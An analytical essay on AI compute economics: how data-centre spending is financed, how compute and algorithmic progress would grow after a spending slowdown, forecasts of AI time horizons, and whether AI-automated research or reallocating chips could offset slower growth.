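Timing is a more serious problem for fast growth than Erdil and Besiroglu's result suggests. Suppose equipment starts to earn money two years after companies pay for it and then works for five years. If spending grows 1.3x a year, the equipment now in use cost 1.9 times this year's budget, so each dollar invested in it has to return about 53 cents this year to pay for the new equipment. If spending grows 2.4x a year, the equipment in use cost only 29% of this year's budget, and each dollar would have to return about $3.40 this year, which almost no investment does. A build-out growing at the recent pace therefore has to draw on outside capital even if every data centre eventually makes a profit.

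For AI to finance its own growth, the output created by one round of investment has to pay for a larger next round:

next round ÷ this round = extra output per dollar over the equipment's life × share reinvested in AI

If a dollar of equipment adds 50 cents of output a year for five years, it adds $2.50. If people reinvest 20% of that in AI, the next round of investment is 50 cents, the one after that is 25 cents, and all the later rounds together add one dollar to the original. Investment stays level from round to round if they reinvest 40%, and grows if they reinvest more. GATE's planner reinvests heavily because it expects full automation. In a market, the share reinvested depends on how much of the extra output AI companies can charge for and how much of that income they spend on compute.

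No one can yet measure how much output AI investment adds over its life, but revenue gives a rough indication. If OpenAI and Anthropic put all their revenue into new data centres, they would cover less than a fifth of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026. This comparison leaves out the four companies' own AI income, but it also ignores the laboratories' other expenses.

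The gap between AI revenue and capex is closing because revenue has been growing faster. If the laboratories' revenue tripled every year while capex grew 70% a year, revenue would catch up in about three years. Revenue would by then be around $3.6 trillion, so a slowdown in sales is at least as likely as a boom that finances itself.

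## How fast AI could improve after spending stops growing quickly

A ceiling on spending slows the growth of compute but does not end it, because each dollar keeps buying more computation. Suppose spending growth falls from 3.6x a year to 1.05x, roughly the pace of the economy, while price-performance keeps improving 1.4x a year. The compute that developers buy each year then grows 1.05 × 1.4, or about 1.5x, instead of 5x. A tenfold increase takes

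ln(10) ÷ ln(1.47) ≈ 6 years

instead of about a year and a half.

The installed stock grows faster than this at first, because the chips being replaced were bought when budgets were much smaller. The table shows an example company whose purchases had been growing 5x a year and whose chips last five years.

| Years after spending slows | Growth in compute bought that year | Growth in installed compute |
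|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5x | 5x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 2 | 1.5x | 1.8x |
| 3 | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 4 | 1.5x | 1.6x |
| 5 | 1.5x | 1.5x |

The company's installed compute still grows tenfold in the first four years. After that, the company has to replace the large amount of hardware it bought during the boom, and its installed compute grows no faster than its purchases.

Spending growth may also fade gradually. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in scale makes a project take about a year longer. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute at the time and was on course to have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing quickly for longer, since a laboratory can give them a larger share of its chips.

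### Better algorithms on the same chips

Developers can also get more out of the chips they already have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute, which includes the gains from better algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. A spending ceiling would remove only part of that growth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* calculates that algorithms improving 3x a year and hardware improving 1.4x would still raise effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of GDP stopped rising.

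The 3x estimate is uncertain. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds only about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of 3x for pre-training, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text, and 3.5x to 10x for the whole process of building a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets 4x to 5x from two families of Meta's Llama models, with intervals from 1x to 10x.

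The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of about 60 each year. Developers who are catching up can copy published methods and train on the output of better models, so their progress is a poor guide to how fast the leading developer could advance without more compute.

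All these estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly. The table shows how fast effective compute grows if the growth of physical compute falls from 5x to 1.47x a year. The third column assumes that algorithms keep improving at their old pace. The last column assumes that algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, to about 24% of its former rate on a logarithmic scale, so that 3x a year becomes 3^0.24, or 1.3x.

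| Algorithmic progress during the boom | Effective compute during the boom | Afterwards, if algorithms keep their pace | Afterwards, if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6x | 8x a year | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| 3x | 15x | 4.4x | 1.9x |
| 10x | 50x | 15x | 2.6x |

With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a tenfold rise in effective compute takes about a year and a half if that pace continues, and about three and a half years if it slows because progress depends on compute. In the slower case, effective compute grows only 2.6x a year even in the table's most optimistic row. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute therefore affects the forecast more than its past rate does.

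### Why algorithmic progress may need more compute

Some methods are only useful in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They varied one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and they judged that other published improvements reduced it by less than another factor of ten.

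They then compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

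The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. It also shows where past gains came from, and the next important method may not need such scale. But if it does, a developer whose training runs have stopped growing will get less from it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100, and further improvements do nothing until the developer gets more compute.

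Researchers also need compute for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If chips become scarce, researchers can plan experiments more carefully or test ideas on smaller models, but nobody knows how much this would compensate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well extra researchers could replace missing compute. Extra researchers can largely replace it in their baseline model, but add almost nothing without extra compute if experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models. Both estimates are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute and wages.

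### The length of tasks under a slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the tasks AI can do if progress depends on compute. Their measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

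Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once growth is steady, A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as E. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

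They checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes models of different sizes built with the same methods. A tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale but flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

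One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows. It predicts that AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

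If the flattening is real, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The strongest assumption is that AI cannot speed up research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out progress driven by software alone.

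OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the data. If that relationship held and compute growth fell to 1.5x a year, the time horizon would double about every 22 months instead of every seven.

Recent progress fits the proportional rule less well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the horizon's recent doubling time at about four months. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over the two years to the end of 2025, doubling about every six months. Growth in time horizons has sped up much more than growth in this one leading company's compute. Better training methods, longer computation before each answer or help from AI in research could explain the difference. If any of these can continue while the stock of chips grows slowly, the forecast delays are too long.

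### Forecasts of a slowdown late in the decade

Vladimir Nesov predicted in *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, that money would be the first limit on scaling. He compared the chips used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones planned for OpenAI's Abilene site in 2026. This was about a 160-fold increase in computing power over four years, or 3.55x a year, while the cost of a training system was rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought $140 billion was barely plausible and $770 billion was implausible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

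Without that success, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance. The largest training systems would become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take

ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 23 years

or until about 2050. In the discussion below the post, he allowed for spending to rise slowly, at about 1.1x a year, which moved the date to 2045.

Nesov's forecast for Abilene was nearly right. The site's IT power in late 2026 was enough for roughly 390,000 of these chips. The later dates depend more on price-performance. One commenter objected that chip companies fund research from sales, so hardware might also improve more slowly once AI spending levelled off. If price-performance improved only 1.2x a year and spending grew 1.05x, a tenfold increase in compute would take ten years instead of six. Nesov replied that the price-performance trend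 had continued after many of its earlier causes had ended, and that research funded by the present boom would take years to reach the market.

Nesov later predicted in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* that training compute would keep growing fairly quickly until 2029 to 2031. By then, each leading company would have about 10 GW, split evenly between training and inference, and would spend at least $100 billion a year on compute. OpenAI may reach 10 GW sooner, since its internal forecast for 2027 is already in the low double digits of gigawatts. That would mean either that growth will slow earlier than Nesov expected or that companies can afford more than he assumed.

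Model quality would probably keep improving quickly for some time after compute growth slowed. One person who replied to Nesov expected a sharp slowdown in compute growth by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use very large systems and to exhaust the ideas they can test on them.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason. He thinks extra compute will bring smaller improvements. He notes in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the error therefore takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. He told 80,000 Hours that developers had already halved it once and would need another million-fold increase to halve it again.

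Developers have recently gained more from reinforcement learning, which trains models on problems with checkable answers, and from longer computation before each answer. Ord thinks both will soon become difficult to scale further. In February 2026 he saw room for about a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning before it used as much compute as pre-training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. Longer computation raises the cost of every answer, which limits how many customers a company can serve and how many can afford the service. Ord expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026.

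Poor returns alone do not show that progress is about to slow, because increases in compute reduced error just as little in the years when models improved most. Ord argues that progress will slow because developers have used up the cheap increases in compute and have not found a new kind of scaling, though he accepts that they may find one. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was still rising about 14 points a year in September 2026, close to its pace since 2024. That is consistent with his timing but shows no sign yet of the slowdown.

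### Whether automated research could make up the difference

Other forecasters expect AI to take over enough of the research to keep progress fast. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, predicts that compute limits will slow progress only somewhat and that AI research will be substantially automated once the horizon reaches tens of hours. In 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

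To cancel out the slowdown completely, automation would have to speed up algorithmic progress enough to make up for all the missing compute. If effective compute had been growing 15x a year and growth in physical compute slowed to 1.47x, algorithms would have to improve about 10x a year instead of 3x. On a logarithmic scale, that is slightly more than twice as fast, and research would have to achieve it while the supply of chips grew much more slowly than before.

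Cunningham and colleagues calculate when AI could accelerate its own progress without any growth in compute or staff. In their model, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises an AI system's score on the Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, and better systems help researchers get more done. But ideas also become harder to find, so research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress at the same speed. For AI to maintain that speed on its own, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%.

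They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by at most about 9%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a 16-point rise since early 2025, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. The true figure is probably lower because staff tend to overstate their gains. At 9% per point, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about half instead of doubling it, so AI would delay the slowdown in research but not prevent it.

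The figure seems to be rising. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. However, more code does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, and contributors may have been choosing larger pieces of work.

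Experiments remain the main obstacle to rapid progress. If they need ever more compute, a million AI researchers will mostly wait for chips, which they also need to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models rapid progress driven by software but explicitly leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments. Models of this kind show only what automated researchers could do if chips were not the constraint.

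Forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely, even without considering a spending ceiling. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Offsetting slower spending growth would take a smaller acceleration, but AI would still have to find better algorithms much faster than people have so far.

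### Moving chips between training, experiments and customers

A company whose stock of chips has stopped growing can still enlarge its training runs by taking chips from other work. For example, a company might use 40% of its compute to serve customers and 60% for research and training, close to Anthropic's estimated split in 2025. If a tenth of the research and training compute goes to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs use 6% of the company's total. Making them five times as large would take another 24% of the total.

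| Choice | Final training | Experiments | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | 6% | 54% | 40% |
| Take chips from experiments | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Take chips from customers | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| Serve the same customers more efficiently | 23% | 54% | 23% |

Taking the chips for the next model from experiments would improve that model, but it cuts the compute available for finding new methods by 44%, which may make later models worse. Taking the chips from customer use instead cuts the capacity to serve customers by 60%.

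More efficient serving avoids both losses. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, each unit of compute could do about 1.8 times as much work for AI agents as a year earlier. If demand stayed the same, a company could move the freed chips to training and make its training run nearly four times as large. Part of the improvement probably came from faster memory in new chips, which a company with ageing chips would not get. The full gain would also require demand to stop growing, and demand has been growing much faster than efficiency.

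The company can reallocate its compute to the final training run only once. Even if it turned away every customer and cancelled every experiment, that run would grow about 17-fold, which is less than two years of growth at 5x a year. Many of the chips would also be at sites too small or too scattered for a large training run.

A company that already divides its compute well has even less to gain by reallocating it. Ord suggests that doubling the compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference might improve capabilities in the ratio 3:1:2. The best split would then be a half, a sixth and a third of the total. On that scale, halving inference to expand pre-training by a third would lose two units of capability and gain only 3 × log₂(4/3), or about 1.2.

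With less capacity available to them, paying customers would face higher prices, stricter usage limits and slower answers. The company might also give them a smaller model, reduce the time it computes before answering, or close products that earn little per chip, as OpenAI did with Sora. Businesses built around AI agents would be hurt most, because an agent that runs for hours uses far more compute than a short conversation. Some customers would move to a competitor, so a laboratory that depends on sales to rent its chips could hold back capacity only briefly.
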